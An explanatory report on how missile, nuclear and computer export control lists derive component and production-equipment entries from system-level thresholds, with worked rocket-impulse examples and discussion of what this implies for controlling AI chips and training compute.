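# Deriving component controls from a system-level capability threshold: missile, nuclear and computer lists, and what they imply for AI hardware

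## How a control list moves from a complete system to its parts

An export control list is a government's list of goods, materials, software and technical knowledge that require an export licence. Most entries on a national list come from agreements among supplier states, as Evans explains in *Revising export control lists* (2014). Three groups of states wrote the agreements that matter most here. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) covers rockets and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear material, the equipment that processes it, and civil goods that could help a weapons programme. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use items (goods with both civil and military uses), including computers and electronics.

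The drafters of some of these lists start from a complete system that states want to withhold, such as a long-range rocket, then work back to its parts and to the factory equipment that makes them. This process, called derivation, has recently been extended to AI. The United States has restricted exports of AI chips since 2022. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, go further and draft a treaty that would prohibit AI training above a set number of arithmetic operations, with inspectors tracking the chips to check compliance. They think this is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and a leading model needs thousands of them. Whether that reasoning works as well for chips as for rockets depends a good deal on how the older lists link a part to a system.

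### Why a list of complete systems fails

If a control list covered only complete rockets able to carry 500 kg for 300 km, the MTCR's threshold, a buyer could order the engine from one country, the guidance set from another and the tanks from a third, then assemble the rocket at home. No seller would have exported a rocket, so none would have broken the rule. A list that covered only complete uranium enrichment plants would be even easier to evade, because builders already assemble these plants on site from separate shipments.

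A buyer can also do the reverse, importing a harmless-looking product and removing the part that matters. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) guards against this for its most sensitive items by treating any system that contains one as equally sensitive, unless the item cannot be separated, removed or duplicated. The dual-use list in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* follows a similar principle, that exporters should not defeat a control by shipping a controlled component inside an uncontrolled product.

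The list therefore has to include parts. But those parts are made of smaller parts, and a drafter who keeps adding them will end up listing screws and steel. Contraband lists have expanded this far before. The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius divided goods into those useful only in war, those of no use in war, and those useful in both war and peace. The Declaration of London of 1909 turned his division into three lists. It also let each state move items to a stricter list on its own authority, and Evans recounts that essentially all trade became contraband during the First World War.

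### The four steps

A derivation that stops somewhere sensible has four steps.

1. **Fix the system threshold.** This is the capability of the complete system at which control begins, with a number attached. It concerns what the system could do and not what its owner intends. The MTCR, for instance, measures a rocket's range fully fuelled and on its best trajectory, whatever operating limits the owner has set.
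2. **State what the system must do physically.** For a rocket that coasts to its target after the engine stops, a range of 300 km implies a speed. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, the speed is the square root of range times gravity: √(300,000 m × 9.81 m/s²), or about 1.7 km per second.
3. **Identify the parts, and the figures for those parts, that this requires.** To bring a given mass to 1.7 km per second, an engine has to deliver a certain push for a certain time. That product of thrust and time can become the figure in a component entry, meaning a line on the list that covers a part, material or subsystem.
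4. **Add the equipment that makes those parts.** The MTCR's term is "production equipment": tooling, jigs, moulds, dies, test gear and other machinery, so long as somebody specially designed or modified it for developing or producing the item.

The last step, controlling production equipment, matters because a buyer who owns the machines can keep making parts without further imports. The MTCR's Guidelines reflect this. Members may transfer a complete rocket above the threshold on rare occasions and with government assurances, but until further notice they will not authorise the transfer of a factory for making one.

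The four steps simplify the process, because states negotiate their lists and have motives besides engineering. The Zangger Committee, a group of nuclear suppliers, drew up the first nuclear equipment list in the early 1970s. Its *History* records that members wanted export conditions "on a basis of fair commercial competition" and took every decision by consensus. An entry can therefore be missing because there was no technical need for it or because one supplier objected.

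### Words that tie a part to a system

Many parts are used in several industries, so a component entry usually includes a qualifying phrase that links the part to the system. Small differences in this phrase greatly change what the entry covers.

In a hypothetical case, one firm develops a pressure sensor for the engine of a rocket above the threshold. The sensor would also work, unaltered, at the bottom of an oil well, though no driller has bought one yet. Another firm makes a sensor for drillers without rockets in mind, but that sensor would also survive in the rocket engine.

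The MTCR Annex defines three phrases that sort these two sensors differently:

- "Specially designed" means that development gave the item unique properties that set it apart for a predetermined purpose. The Annex reads this very strictly: a part specially designed for a missile counts as such only if it "has no other function or use". The rocket firm's sensor would work in an oil well, so it falls outside.
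- "Designed or modified" means that the item has properties that make it fit for a particular application, and other uses do not matter. The rocket firm's sensor is now inside and the drilling firm's is still outside.
- "Usable in" (or "capable of") means suitable for the purpose, whatever the maker had in mind. Both sensors are inside. The Annex's own example is that any memory circuit built to military specification is capable of operating in a guidance system.

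American rules also use the term "specially designed", but their test depends on what a part's maker built it for and where people use it, whereas the MTCR's depends on what the part could do. BIS, the Bureau of Industry and Security in the US Commerce Department, starts by counting any part that is for use in or with a listed item, then makes exceptions. Screws, washers, springs, wire and solder never count. Neither does a part that matches one used in an unlisted product that is in production, or a part that its maker developed for general use, provided the maker has documents from the time to prove it. The rocket firm's sensor therefore counts as specially designed until an ordinary drilling rig in production uses the same one.

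That gap has come up in court. Hart, an exporter's compliance director, pointed out in comments on the American definition that a US appeals court had dismissed the MTCR's reading as "not relevant" in the Lachman case. The same two words can cover different goods on different lists.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty uses the phrase "especially designed or prepared" for equipment whose export requires international safeguards, but does not define it. Defining it was one of the Zangger Committee's two jobs. The committee produced a list of equipment (the Trigger List) and an annex that has become more detailed through eight rounds of clarification. If the two sensors were used in an enrichment plant instead of a rocket, "designed" would cover the one that a firm developed for the plant. On a plain reading, "prepared" would also cover a drilling sensor that somebody later adapted for the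 plant, for example by relining it to resist corrosive uranium gas.

| Wording | Sensor developed for the controlled system | Sensor developed for oil wells |
|---|---|---|
| "Specially designed" (MTCR) | Outside, because it has another use | Outside |
| "Designed or modified" (MTCR) | Inside | Outside |
| "Usable in" (MTCR) | Inside | Inside |
| "Specially designed" (BIS) | Inside, until an unlisted product in production uses the same sensor | Outside |
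| "Especially designed or prepared" (nuclear treaty) | Inside | Outside, unless somebody adapts it |

None of these wordings is best in every respect. Under the MTCR's "specially designed", a seller can avoid the control by finding a second use for the part. Under "usable in", every driller needs a licence, and officials have to find the one suspicious order among thousands of routine ones. "Usable in" therefore tends to need a performance threshold, so that the entry covers only sensors above it.

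### Three questions for every entry

A derived entry can fail in three distinct ways, which gives three questions to put to rocket motors, centrifuge parts and memory chips alike.

One test for controlling a part is whether the system needs it. If a builder can reach the threshold without the part, controlling it costs exporters money and does little to hinder the builder. Under the American rules, BIS applies a version of this test to technical know-how. Suppose a product is controlled if it runs at 400 MHz or above. Techniques A, B and C together get a manufacturer to 399 MHz, and adding D and E gets it to 400 MHz. Only D and E are "required" for the controlled product, so only they are controlled, even though nobody could build the product without A, B and C.

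A listed figure can largely separate dangerous uses from ordinary ones, as it does for graphite. Some reactors use graphite to slow neutrons, and boron in the graphite would absorb those neutrons. The Trigger List, reprinted in the IAEA's *Communication of 29 May 2014 received from the Permanent Mission of Canada* (2014), therefore covers graphite with impurities equivalent to less than 5 parts per million of boron and a density above 1.50 g/cm³. Plenty of graphite fails the purity test and needs no further review, but some very pure graphite goes to other industries, so the exporting government must still decide whether a given shipment is for a reactor.

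Some control figures stay useful longer than others as technology changes. The graphite figure still holds because neutrons behave as they did in 1974. A figure for computer speed goes out of date as chips get faster, and a machine that only a weapons laboratory could once afford becomes office equipment. How often states revise a list also matters, and Evans notes that they update some lists every year and leave others alone for many years.

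### AI hardware, and how to count training

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until its output improves. Nearly all of the arithmetic consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. An accelerator chip is a processor built to do many of these multiplications at once. Computing capacity is usually expressed in terms of Nvidia's H100, which is no longer a new chip and can perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked in layers right beside the accelerator to feed it data quickly. The interconnect carries data between chips and between servers. A cluster is a large group of chips joined by the interconnect to work on one model. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on a cluster of 16,384 H100s, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for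 the European Commission's research centre.

Two quantities are easy to confuse. Training compute is the total number of operations that went into a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The processing rate is the number of operations per second, written FLOP/s. They are related as distance is to speed. One follows from the other only with a time attached:

training compute = number of chips × peak processing rate × utilisation × seconds

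Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that a real training run achieves. Erben and colleagues put it at 20% to 60% for language models. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier calculation to finish. The formula has no term for memory, but HBM affects the result through utilisation.

An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives AI companies the same formula. In one of its worked examples, training a language model took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation, which gives 370,000 × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion FLOP per second × 0.5, or roughly 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about a fifteenth of the 10²⁵ FLOP above which EU law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities". On paper, a company could train the same model with 1,000 chips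 in about 15 days or with 100 chips in about five months, since both use the same 370,000 chip-hours.

The inputs are rough. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, and a threefold range in utilisation means a threefold range in the number of chips a given training run needs. Halving the bit length of numbers typically doubles a chip's operations per second, as Erben and colleagues explain, but the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its number format. A developer who moves from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can therefore reach a given total in about half the time on the same hardware.

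American chip controls deal with number format differently. The October 2023 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, 2023), rewrote the main entry for AI chips around a measure called total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. A multiplication and the addition that follows it count as two operations, as they do on manufacturers' data sheets. For an H100 at 16 bits, TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. At 8 bits the chip does about twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so the TPP is about the same and a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting a different format.

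TPP can also be added across chips. Licence applicants must give a total for each product they export by adding the TPP of every chip inside, according to the US trade regulations reprinted on the site CustomsMobile. A server with eight H100s has a total TPP of 126,592. This total is still a measure of rate. To derive a TPP figure for a single chip from a limit on training compute, a drafter has to assume a number of chips, a utilisation and a length of time, none of which is a property of the chip.

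## Rockets: how the missile regime lists subsystems and the equipment that makes them

The MTCR Annex lists equipment ranging from complete rockets to ball bearings. Item 1 covers complete rockets and drones above the 500 kg and 300 km threshold. Item 2 covers their main subsystems, such as engines and guidance sets. Most of the later items cover smaller parts, propellants, materials and test equipment, but Items 19 and 20 cover systems and subsystems that fall short of Items 1 and 2. Members presume against exporting anything in Items 1 and 2, which form Category I, and judge exports of all other items, which form Category II, case by case.

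### Where the threshold came from

In the late 1970s, US officials began to worry about rocket programmes in Israel, Libya, South Korea, Taiwan and India, because each country was also pursuing civilian and suspected military nuclear programmes. All five depended on components, know-how and manufacturing technology from a few mostly industrialised countries, according to *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (Bowen, 1997). In 1980 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency warned that a buyer could acquire American missile technology "component by component" through normal commercial licences. President Reagan ordered a response in November 1982, and the United States and six allies announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in April 1987.

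The founders based their two numbers on what a new nuclear state would need. As Bowen explains, 500 kg was their estimate of the minimum weight of an unsophisticated nuclear warhead, and 300 km matched the distances in the most compact regions where somebody might use one, mainly the Middle East. Ozga (1994), in *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime*, cites a Canadian government paper from the day of the announcement that gives much the same reasons and adds that 300 km was a convenient and achievable figure for states to agree on.

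The range threshold is just above the 280 km range of the Scud-B, a missile that the Soviet Union was selling to several Arab states. Other thresholds were possible, and in 1989 a Soviet deputy foreign minister, Victor Karpov, said he would prefer 200 kg and 150 km. The founders also left out manned aircraft, so a country could deliver the same warhead by bomber without importing anything on the list. A US official argued at the time that missiles were faster and harder to anticipate, and that similar controls were not feasible for an aircraft market worth tens of billions of dollars a year.

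A rocket also has no single range, because it flies further with a lighter load. Under the simplified physics set out below, a simple rocket with 665 kg of propellant carries 600 kg about 240 km, 500 kg for 300 km and 400 kg about 385 km. A seller could truthfully advertise only the first or last of these combinations, neither of which reaches both thresholds. The MTCR Annex therefore requires governments to consider this trade-off when they review an application.

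The trade-off caused a long dispute over China's M-11, an export missile with a stated range of 280 km. According to Bowen, the US government argued that with a smaller warhead the missile could fly more than 300 km while still carrying more than 500 kg, and it imposed sanctions over transfers of M-11 technology to Pakistan. China's leaders denied that the missile exceeded the threshold.

### The six subsystems in Item 2

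Each entry in Item 2 corresponds to something that the complete rocket has to do.

| Subsystem | What the rocket needs it for | Figure in the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket stages | Carrying engine and propellant as one unit, then dropping away when empty | None |
| Re-entry vehicles | Protecting the warhead from heat and vibration on the way down | None |
| Motors and engines | Bringing the payload up to speed | Total impulse of at least 1.1 × 10⁶ newton-seconds |
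| Guidance sets | Keeping the rocket on course | Error of 3.33% of range or less |
| Thrust vector control | Steering the rocket by redirecting its exhaust | None |
| Arming and fuzing mechanisms | Keeping the warhead safe until it nears the target, then firing it | None |

Only two of the six subsystems have a performance figure. The other four rely on the phrase "usable in" a Category I system, which works well where a part has few other uses. *Item 2 Complete Subsystems*, a chapter from an older edition of the US government's handbook to the Annex, gives no other use for a rocket stage. An inspector may still miss a liquid-fuel stage, because it travels empty, weighs little for its size and can pass as routine hardware without warning labels. A solid-fuel stage is full of propellant and has to travel as an explosive.

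The entry for re-entry vehicles includes heat shields of ceramic or ablative material (material that burns away and carries heat with it) and lightweight heat sinks. A country that wanted only a 300 km missile, which is at the threshold, would not need them. According to the *Item 2 Complete Subsystems* chapter, a simple steel skin is enough for ranges under about 1,000 km, and only longer ranges require composite shields or massive heat sinks. The drafters derived this entry from the more capable rockets above the threshold.

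The guidance figure is very loose. An error of 3.33% at 300 km means that half the payloads land within 10 km of the target, which would be useless for most conventional warheads. Range grows with the square of speed, so a 3.33% error in range corresponds to an error of about 1.7% in speed when the engine stops, or 29 m/s out of 1,716. The entry covers any guidance set that can manage this. Ships, aircraft and some land vehicles also use guidance and navigation sets, which have shrunk from as much as 100 kg to a few kilograms. The figure therefore covers nearly everything useful to a missile builder but does little to exclude ordinary equipment. For that, the entry relies mostly on the words "usable in" and on an exception for sets designed for manned aircraft or for missiles with a range under 300 km.

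Nearly every ballistic missile needs thrust vector control. The MTCR Annex covers it by function and gives five examples, including a swivelling nozzle, vanes in the exhaust and fluid injected into the nozzle, so a builder can't avoid the control by switching methods. Arming and fuzing mechanisms are harder to define. Manufacturers tailor them to a particular missile and usually assemble them from separate parts. The underlying technology appears in all explosive munitions, and road builders and miners use similar firing circuits.

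### Working out the impulse figure

Total impulse is thrust multiplied by burning time. It also equals the mass of propellant multiplied by the speed of the exhaust, so a reader can check the listed figure of 1.1 × 10⁶ newton-seconds against the system threshold.

This calculation is only an illustration. It assumes a single-stage rocket, no air resistance, a flat Earth and a burn too short for gravity to slow the rocket. It also assumes that the exhaust leaves at 2,300 m/s and that the structure weighs 15% as much as the propellant.

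1. A range of 300 km requires a speed of about 1,716 m/s when the engine stops.
2. The standard rocket equation sets the speed gained equal to the exhaust speed times the natural logarithm of (starting mass ÷ final mass). The starting mass must therefore be e^(1,716 ÷ 2,300), or 2.11, times the final mass.
3. If P is the propellant mass in kilograms, then (500 + 1.15P) ÷ (500 + 0.15P) = 2.11, which gives P ≈ 665 kg.
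4. The total impulse is 665 × 2,300, or about 1.5 × 10⁶ newton-seconds.

The listed figure is more than a quarter below this. In the same model, a motor at the listed limit would carry 500 kg only about 200 km, or 360 kg for 300 km. Real rockets need a good deal more impulse than the modelled rocket, because air resistance and gravity slow them. The modelled rocket weighs about 1,265 kg at launch, whereas the US government's *MTCR Annex Handbook* (2017) gives 5,000 kg as a typical minimum for a fuelled Category I rocket.

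The older handbook describes a motor at the limit, with about 450 kg of propellant in a case 4 m long and half a metre across, but it does not explain why the limit was set at that value. It also gives the limit as 2.5 × 10⁵ pound-seconds, so the drafters may have picked a round number in American units.

Still, the number makes engineering sense as a lower bound. Even with a weightless structure and a solid propellant with an exhaust speed of 3,000 m/s, about the best available, a rocket would need about 1.16 × 10⁶ newton-seconds to carry 500 kg for 300 km. No single solid-fuel motor below the listed figure could carry that payload that far. A threshold of 1.5 × 10⁶ newton-seconds would have missed the better designs.

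However, a builder could strap together two motors of 7.7 × 10⁵ newton-seconds each. The pair would supply the 1.5 × 10⁶ newton-seconds that the model rocket needs, and neither motor would meet the motor entry. The stage entry covers them if a supplier ships them assembled as a stage, but Item 2's figure does not cover them if the supplier ships them separately. This weakness is much worse for a threshold on a single AI chip, since developers always train large models on many chips at once.

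Liquid-fuel engines cause a different problem. A solid motor contains its propellant, so its impulse is fixed at the factory, but *Item 20 Other Complete Subsystems*, another chapter of the older handbook, points out that any liquid engine can produce more impulse with larger tanks. Its example is a small engine for adjusting a spacecraft's path, which gives 440 newtons of thrust, too little to lift a 50 kg weight. The engine can run for up to 2,000 seconds, which gives a total impulse of 8.8 × 10⁵ newton-seconds, comparable to that of a sizeable rocket motor.

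The current MTCR wording deals with this by applying the figure to the propulsion system that an engine belongs to, or was designed or modified for. An exporter then has to know about the tanks as well as the engine. The same difficulty arose with chips in Section 1, because a processing rate gives a total only when multiplied by a length of time.

### Dropping the payload requirement: Items 19 and 20

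By the early 1990s, members had become more concerned about chemical and biological weapons. As Ozga notes, small rockets can carry such warheads, even with payloads and ranges well below 500 kg and 300 km. In January 1993 members extended their guidelines to missiles for all weapons of mass destruction, and they began to consider a buyer's intended use of a missile, regardless of its range and payload. They also added Item 19, which covers complete rockets and drones with a range of at least 300 km and any payload, and Item 20, which covers stages and motors for them.

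Without a minimum payload, no definite motor figure can be derived, because propellant and impulse in the model above grow in proportion to payload. Members nevertheless chose a figure, and Item 20 covers motors from 8.41 × 10⁵ newton-seconds up to 1.1 × 10⁶, where Item 2 begins. In the model, the lower limit corresponds to carrying about 275 kg for 300 km. A rocket that carries 100 kg the same distance falls under Item 19, but its motor would be far too small for Item 20.

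The new band also separates products that are nearly identical. The *Item 20 Other Complete Subsystems* chapter describes the smaller solid motors as similar to larger ones in every respect except perhaps size. They look the same, work the same way and are shipped in the same packaging. Liquid engines in the band are rare.

Item 20 includes only stages and motors and has no equivalent of Item 2's entries for guidance, re-entry or fuzing. Lowering the thresholds further would have been commercially awkward because, as Ozga observes, members regularly exported smaller missile systems to non-members.

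Item 19 of the MTCR Annex also controls drones without regard to range or payload. It covers any drone that can fly itself, or that an operator can fly beyond direct sight, if it has an aerosol sprayer holding more than 20 litres. This criterion follows directly from how someone would spread a chemical or biological agent. It also covers farm drones, and the Annex's own examples of an aerosol include pesticide for crop dusting. Tank size is therefore useful for judging how a drone could be misused, but it gives almost no information about the buyer.

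### Factories, components and machines

The Guidelines don't explain why they bar exports of rocket factories outright but allow rare exports of complete rockets. One reason follows from the assurances a member must obtain before exporting anything else in Category I. The buyer's government promises to use the item only for its stated purpose and not to copy it without consent. A supplier has some hope of keeping track of one rocket, but a factory exists to make copies, so the same promise would give little protection.

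The bar on production facilities applies only to those "specially designed" for Category I items. "Production facilities" means production equipment and its software, integrated into an installation. The MTCR interprets "specially designed" strictly, so a machine that can make some other type of component, such as a general-purpose machine tool in the same building, would not qualify. The equipment that does qualify is mostly tooling. The 2017 handbook describes moulds, dies and mandrels (the forms around which workers shape a part) that usually suit only one component, along with large jigs that hold tanks, motor cases and engines in line during assembly.

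Members took time to agree on this. The original guidelines did not define production facilities, and when members later compared their national lists, they found they were not controlling the same goods. Bowen still described the concept of production facilities as a problem in 1997. The Item 20 band also complicates matters, because equipment for making a motor just below 1.1 × 10⁶ newton-seconds may be indistinguishable from equipment for making one just above it.

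Item 3 extends the derivation to the components of engines and motors and the machines that make them. For a solid motor it lists the case, the insulation and the nozzle. For a liquid engine it lists combustion chambers, propellant tanks, valves and pumps. Many of these entries have numerical thresholds that reflect the severe conditions inside a rocket. For example, a pump for liquid propellant is listed only if it turns at 8,000 revolutions per minute or more, or delivers propellant at a pressure of at least 7 megapascals (about 70 times atmospheric pressure).

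The ball-bearing entry has no qualifying phrase, so it covers any radial bearing of a very high precision grade whose bore, outer diameter and width fall within set limits, regardless of maker or purpose. Exporters can apply it easily because the catalogue lists a bearing's grade and dimensions, but some bearings for ordinary machinery need a licence as a result.

Item 3 also covers some of the machines that the ban on factories does not. Flow-forming machines use rollers to press a spinning piece of metal against a mandrel, stretching it into a thin, strong tube, which is a good way to make a motor case. Because these machines also make civil products, a control limited to "specially designed" equipment would miss them. The MTCR entry covers flow-forming machines that can be used to make rocket propulsion parts, can be fitted with computer control, and can coordinate more than two axes at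 once.

A thin case saves weight, but a builder can partly make up for a heavier one by adding propellant. If the structure in the model rocket weighed 30% as much as the propellant instead of 15%, the rocket would need about 830 kg of propellant instead of 665 kg. That increase of about 25% is manageable for a 300 km missile, but the extra propellant needed grows with range. As with heat shields, controlling the machine that makes thin cases therefore does more to prevent a long-range missile than one at the threshold.

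Propellant mixers are similar. Item 4 covers batch mixers that work under vacuum, control the temperature and hold at least 110 litres. Solid propellant weighs very roughly 1.7 kg per litre, so a mixer of that size produces less than 200 kg at a time, and the model rocket would take about four batches. A smaller mixer would take more batches, with more chances to get one wrong. Even this control was hard to put into practice. Bowen cites a Pentagon official who complained in January 1989 that he had spent two years trying to get the US Commerce Department to control batch mixers under the regime.

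American exports to Iraq before the Gulf War showed that the Annex, however detailed, could not include every item with a possible use in missiles. At the time, the Commerce Department had no legal authority to stop an unlisted export on missile grounds. In December 1990 the US government began to require a licence for any export, listed or not, that an exporter knew might be going to a missile project of concern. The MTCR Guidelines now include a similar rule. A derived list therefore also needs a rule that covers unlisted items based on who the buyer is, and that rule works only if somebody knows the buyer's identity.

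### Exceptions, and systems that contain a Category I item

One removable Category I item makes a whole system Category I, so some rockets fall in that category even though they are far below the payload threshold. For example, a research rocket that carries only 100 kg of instruments is in Category I if its motor has a total impulse of 1.2 × 10⁶ newton-seconds, because the motor is a Category I item.

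Applied literally, the rule would also cover many satellites. A satellite often has a small engine, known as an apogee engine, that pushes it into its final orbit. An engine of 440 newtons that fires for a total of 2,500 seconds reaches 1.1 × 10⁶ newton-seconds, which would make the satellite a Category I system. The MTCR Annex therefore lets members treat liquid-fuel satellite engines as Category II if their thrust in a vacuum is no more than 1 kilonewton.

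This exception works because the two uses can be told apart by thrust but not by total impulse. An engine with 1 kilonewton of thrust can support about 100 kg against gravity. The model rocket has a mass of 1,265 kg, so it would need more than 12 times that thrust to leave the ground.

The older handbook has a different test for the same exception: a nozzle throat no wider than 20 mm and a chamber pressure of 15 bar or less. Multiplying that pressure by the area of the throat gives about 470 newtons of thrust, and a nozzle in a vacuum can nearly double that, so the old limits also allowed a little under 1 kilonewton. Members later replaced the two design limits with a limit on thrust, which kept the exception much the same in substance. An engine with a higher pressure and a narrower throat can now qualify if its thrust is low enough.

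There is also an exception for re-entry vehicles that carry something other than a weapon. Capsules that return astronauts must survive heating as warheads do, but the *Item 2 Complete Subsystems* chapter notes that their makers do not design them for a weapon's accuracy or typical re-entry conditions. The exception has no numerical threshold and depends on what the maker designed the vehicle for.

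An item that falls under either exception is still controlled. The exporter must obtain a statement of how the buyer will use the subsystem, and must limit the quantity to what that use requires. The quantity limit is useful because an official can notice an excessive order without inspecting the hardware. For example, a satellite company has no obvious reason to order 50 apogee engines for two satellites.

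### Which figures have lasted

The older handbook gives the same impulse and guidance figures as the current Annex, which dates from March 2024. That edition changed only one entry, on a type of high-strength steel, and the EU still used it for its own list in November 2025, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025).

The impulse figure has been stable for a physical reason. Better propellants and lighter cases reduce the impulse that a rocket needs, but only towards a limit, and the listed figure is already close to it. The wording around the figure has changed more. The older text covers solid-fuel and liquid-fuel engines. The current text also covers hybrid motors, which combine a solid fuel with a liquid oxidiser, and gel-propellant motors, which members added in 2017 (Murphy, 2017). In 2019, members also revised the description of thrust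 vector control and some accuracy parameters for guidance and navigation (Murphy, 2019).

The missile regime has changed its thresholds for small jet engines, which power cruise missiles and drones. *Item 3 Propulsion Components and Equipment*, the older handbook's chapter on engines, lists engines above 1,000 newtons of thrust that burn no more than 0.13 kg of fuel per newton per hour. The current Annex starts at 400 newtons and allows up to 0.15 kg, so it covers smaller and less efficient engines. It also adds limits on weight and diameter. Small civil aircraft and helicopters use similar engines, and no physical threshold separates the engines that are useful for missiles from the rest.

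The system threshold still describes ballistic missiles well enough, but it fits drones less well. The 2017 handbook's Item 1 systems include large reconnaissance drones, some of which fly over hurricanes to improve forecasts. New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* reproduces a speech in which a US official described 500 kg and 300 km as a 1980s benchmark that had aged badly for drones.

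Item 13 of the Annex covers computers but sets no speed threshold. It applies to computers designed or modified for a Category I system that are ruggedised, hardened against radiation, or rated to run continuously from below −45°C to above 55°C. Guiding a rocket takes little computation by modern standards, and the hard part is building a computer that survives the flight, so faster chips have not made the entry obsolete. The same approach does not work for AI chips, because their speed is the reason to control them.

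### The space-launch objection

Satellite launchers use the same stages, engines, guidance and steering as ballistic missiles. One objection is that if controls on these parts cannot be limited to missiles, they obstruct peaceful space programmes and give rich countries a way to protect their own launch industries.

The technical part of this is correct. The 2017 handbook states that the critical differences between a space launcher and a ballistic missile are payload and intended use, and that a launcher with a weapon and different guidance software can serve as a ballistic missile. Changing the thresholds would not help, because any threshold low enough to include a 300 km missile will include most launchers. Orbital speed is about 7.8 km per second, more than four times the speed such a missile needs, so a launcher for satellites well under 500 kg can often carry 500 kg much further than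 300 km.

Bowen reports that the United States took about 18 months to persuade the other six founding governments that controls on missile technology had to cover space-launch technology as well. Under the Guidelines, the regime is not designed to impede national space programmes as long as these "could not contribute to delivery systems for weapons of mass destruction". Almost any launcher programme could contribute to such systems, so this assurance covers few of them.

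Argentina's Condor II is the best case for including launchers. Argentina presented it as a rocket for civilian satellites, and firms in several western European countries supplied technology for it. In July 1988 US intelligence revealed that the project aimed to give Iraq and Egypt 200 missiles each. Argentina announced its cancellation in 1990, which Bowen attributes largely to the members' embargo and American diplomatic pressure. The cancellation is also fairly good evidence that builders needed the listed parts and could not easily make them. But not every supplier took part, and North Korea kept selling missiles and production technology to Iran and Syria.

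A launcher lacks some parts of a missile, notably a re-entry vehicle and a fuzing system. A US intelligence estimate from the mid-1990s concluded that turning a launcher into an intercontinental missile would be about as hard as developing such a missile from scratch. Congressional auditors criticised the estimate for presenting assumptions like this one as facts. Even if the estimate was right about intercontinental missiles, the conversion is much easier for a missile with a range of 300 km, because a steel skin is enough to protect it during re-entry.

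Members disagreed repeatedly over individual sales. In 1989 France planned to transfer technology for its Viking rocket engine to Brazil. According to Ozga, a French embassy spokesman said the regime allowed such transfers with adequate safeguards, while US officials pointed to Brazil's history of building military rockets from its civilian programme. The US government eventually talked France out of the transfer, but had trouble holding to the same position itself. Brazil had sent rocket casings to the United States for heat treatment. The State Department considered this acceptable, the Pentagon called it a clear violation, and seven casings went back to Brazil.

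A Russian sale to India shows how little the impulse figure helps in such cases. In 1990 the Soviet space agency agreed to supply India's space agency with cryogenic engines, which burn very cold liquefied gases, and the technology to make them. Cryogenic propellants are hard to store, so these engines suit a scheduled satellite launch much better than a missile that must stand ready for months. Their total impulse still puts them in Category I. The United States imposed sanctions on the Russian and Indian organisations, while Moscow maintained that the deal was consistent with its commitments.

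In September 1993 the US government stopped requiring new members to give up their civilian rockets, provided that they abandoned offensive missile programmes and enforced effective export controls. Once inside the regime, they could apply to other members for controlled space-launch technology. Argentina, Brazil, Russia and South Africa, all former targets of the regime, had joined by 1997. A Brazilian request for an engine was now judged on Brazil's record and promises, because the engine itself could not show whether it would be used in a missile or a space launcher.

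## Uranium enrichment: equipment "especially designed or prepared"

More than 99% of natural uranium is uranium-238. Most of the rest is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction in most reactors and in uranium bombs. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Fuel for a typical power reactor needs a few per cent and a bomb needs far more, but the same kind of machine can enrich uranium to either level. A list that covered only enrichment plants built for weapons would leave out many plants that could make weapons material.

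Under Article III.2 of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a member may supply nuclear equipment to a country without nuclear weapons only if the nuclear material involved is under safeguards. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts the material to weapons. The condition applies to anything "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce special fissionable material (plutonium, uranium-233 and uranium enriched above its natural level), but the article does not name specific machines or parts.

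### One line in the first Trigger List

Fifteen supplier states began meeting in Vienna in 1971 to settle what "especially designed or prepared" covered. Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, chaired the meetings. The states agreed on a text in 1972 but chose not to make it legally binding, and each member would apply it through its own export laws (Zangger Committee, 2026). In August 1974 ten governments sent the text to the IAEA, which circulated it in September as INFCIRC/209. The list is called the "Trigger List" because exporting an item on it triggers safeguards.

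British negotiators worked to keep the list as short as possible, according to a summary of Foreign Office files, *Pages 22-28 from FCO 96991* (2023). They favoured reactor components that were easy to recognise and essential to the reactor's operation. They left out casks for shipping spent fuel and, in the final text, every coolant pump except those for liquid metal.

Reactor equipment takes up most of the equipment list in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1974). Pressure vessels, fuelling machines, control rods and several kinds of tube have separate entries, some with numerical values. For reprocessing, the chemical extraction of plutonium from used fuel, the list covers complete plants and two items of equipment: machines for chopping up the fuel and tanks for dissolving it.

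The list has one line on enrichment, which covers equipment, other than analytical instruments, especially designed or prepared for separating uranium isotopes. The annex meant to clarify this entry adds only that it covers every major piece of equipment that meets the same description. An exporter could not have used the annex to determine whether a motor or a valve counted.

### A threshold without a number

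The system threshold for enrichment is a function, separating uranium isotopes, with no minimum performance. A laboratory centrifuge that enriches a trace of uranium meets the enrichment entry just as an industrial one does, whereas a rocket enters Category I only if it can carry 500 kg for 300 km. The drafters did set a minimum in their reactor entry, which excluded "zero energy" reactors, defined as those designed to produce no more than 100 grams of plutonium a year.

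The 1974 text does not explain the difference, but it has a good technical reason. One centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly, so a plant links many thousands of them in chains called cascades. A builder could get around any limit on a single machine's output by installing more machines, just as a rocket builder could strap together two motors that each fall below a limit on motors. A limit on the whole plant would work little better, because a builder can start with a small cascade and extend it.

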